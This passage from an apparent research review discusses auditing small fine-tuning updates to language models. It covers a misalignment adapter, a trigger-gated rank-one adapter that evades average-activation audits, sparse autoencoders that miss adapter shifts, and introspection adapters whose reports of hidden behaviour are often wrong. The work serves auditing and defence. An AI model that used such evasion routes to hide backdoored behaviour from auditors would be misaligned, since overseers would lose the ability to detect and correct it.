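Sinii and colleagues gave examples of tokens that a vector favoured but did not fully explain why accuracy rose, even though the vector had only one layer left to pass through. TinyLoRA would be harder to explain, although it has far fewer trained numbers, because those numbers change 196 matrices at once.

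A small update makes it clear where the fine-tuned model starts to differ from the original. With an adapter on only one layer, the two models are identical up to that layer, and an interpreter can vary the adapter's strength and follow the difference through later layers.

### Auditing small updates

Small updates are easy to remove while they remain separate from the model. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility as an advantage of steering and separate adapters over full fine-tuning. If a developer has merged a rank-one adapter into the weights, an auditor can recover it by subtracting the original weights, if they are available. Recovery becomes harder once the developer trains the model further, and Glass and colleagues found that an edit can stay in the weights while the behaviour it controls changes.

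A small update can still be harmful, as the 38-kilobyte misalignment adapter shows. Its small size can even be a reason for concern. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, so if a tiny update unlocks a dangerous one, anyone with the weights may be able to do the same.

The 2025 work on readable traces found that the average activation difference often reveals the subject of a narrow fine-tune. The method works only if the shift also appears in ordinary text. A rank-one adapter whose gain is 1 at a trigger and 0 elsewhere does not change activations on text without the trigger. An auditor who compares only average activations on such text would miss the adapter's effect, but one who has the adapter can search for inputs that produce a high gain.

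Tools built for the base model may also miss what an adapter adds. Prasanth K passed the shifts caused by LoRA adapters through sparse autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 2 9B. The reconstruction error was 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of the shift, so predicting no shift would have been more accurate. For autoencoders trained on the shifts themselves, the error was 0.34 to 0.65 times the size of the shift.

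This comparison exaggerates the problem because the original autoencoders learned to reconstruct whole activations, including a constant offset. A difference between two activations has a different size and no such offset, so the autoencoders could fail on it even if the adapter used only features they had already learned. A fairer test would run them on the base and adapted activations separately and compare the features. Until someone does that, an auditor shouldn't conclude that an adapter does nothing just because a base-model tool finds nothing.

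Asking the model about its own behaviour is no safer unless its answers are checked. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an introspection adapter that other researchers had trained on many models with known hidden behaviours. It was meant to make new models describe their own hidden behaviours. Across seven behaviours, the rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero. For behaviours that were never reported correctly, more than 95% of the answers described a wrong behaviour. Their own adapters detected all seven and produced roughly half as many false reports, but an auditor needs the model's fine-tuning data to train one.
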